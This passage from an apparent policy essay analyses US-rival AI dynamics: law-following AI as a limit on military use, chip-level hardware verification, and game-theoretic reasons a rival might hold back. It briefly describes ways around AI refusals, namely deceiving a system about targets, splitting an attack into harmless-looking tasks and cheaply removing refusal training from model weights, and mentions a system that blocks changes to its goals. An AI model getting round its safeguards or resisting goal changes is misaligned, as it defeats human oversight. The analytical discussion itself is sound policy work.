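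A law-following system would stop only what the law forbids. The Coons-Reed bill exempts non-lethal cyber capabilities from most of its requirements, so an agent that obeyed it perfectly could probably still shut down B's radars. Older laws may fit AI even less well. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI, and that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent. The 2002 torture memo excused interrogators who did not specifically intend to cause severe pain, and it is unclear what would count as specific intent in a machine.

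Someone would also have to decide what the law means. If the system treated the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions as binding, another secret memo could release it from a legal limit. If it relied on its own reading of the law, the government would be giving an AI system the power to block military orders. An enemy who understood the system's legal rules might find ways to make it refuse orders when they mattered most.

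An operator could also deceive the system, for example by telling it that B's radars were targets on an American test range, or divide the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Patell and Guest note that making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests is an unsolved problem, and that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. The limit would also have to pass to each new system that AI helped to build. A system that prevented people from changing its goals might preserve the limit, but it would be dangerous if those goals were wrong.

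B would need evidence that every powerful American system, including any secret one, had the limit. Devices on AI chips might provide some of this evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a processor to each chip that could let others verify claims about what the chip had done and would do. Rival governments would first have to trust the design. People have long suspected the National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, so China would have reason to worry about a chip that Americans had designed alone.

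One solution is for each side to supply its own processor for every chip, so that the chip locks if the two processors' results don't match. Each side could also build the protective casing for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make the casing hard to open. Inspectors would then test a sample of the finished devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one in every thousand finished devices would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one.

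The necessary hardware might take several years to develop, and law-following AI is at an early stage. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it only "plausibly desirable". If law-following AI worked and B could inspect it, B would need to rely less on A's courts, soldiers or voters. Without inspection, B would have to trust the American government's word about its software as well as its intentions.

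### Why a rival might wait anyway

The model is pessimistic partly because it assumes that A will certainly gain a decisive advantage. B may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that A will get one, or that A would use it to dominate B. Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming paper in which Coates concludes that powerful AI is unlikely to provide a decisive advantage, even to a country that has it alone.

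Because all three conditions must hold for B to be dominated, its doubts about them multiply. With the numbers above, B attacks if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of domination. If it gives each condition an even chance, the overall chance is 12.5 per cent, so it attacks. If American reforms lower only the chance of the third condition, from 50 to 35 per cent, the overall chance falls to just under 9 per cent, and B waits. Modest reforms would therefore be enough to stop a rival near its threshold from attacking, but they would do little to reassure one that was certain of all three conditions.

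An aggressive government may also gain less from dominance than B fears. The United States could use AI to become much richer without attacking anyone, so the gain in the model is only what dominance would add to that. Dominating other countries would also destroy a reputation that might be useful to the United States in a peaceful world. Patell and Guest think this gives some reason for restraint but probably not enough on its own.

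Governments have sometimes accepted limits that made an enemy feel safer. Patell and Guest note that at points in the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war. Its leaders could accept the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate because they had their own reasons not to give Moscow a motive to strike first.

A's restraint may also need to last only until B catches up or finds another way to protect itself. In the earlier illustration of changing governments, B could trust A for two presidential terms but not three. If B expected to close the gap within two or three years, it could accept a much higher chance per term that A would turn aggressive.

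However, a short lead can also tempt an aggressive state to use its advantage before losing it. If breaking a promise gained an aggressive A 6 but brought a penalty of 10, A would keep the promise. If A also expected to lose 5 by keeping it and letting B catch up, A would do better to break it, for a net loss of 4. The penalty would have to be at least 11 for A to keep the promise.
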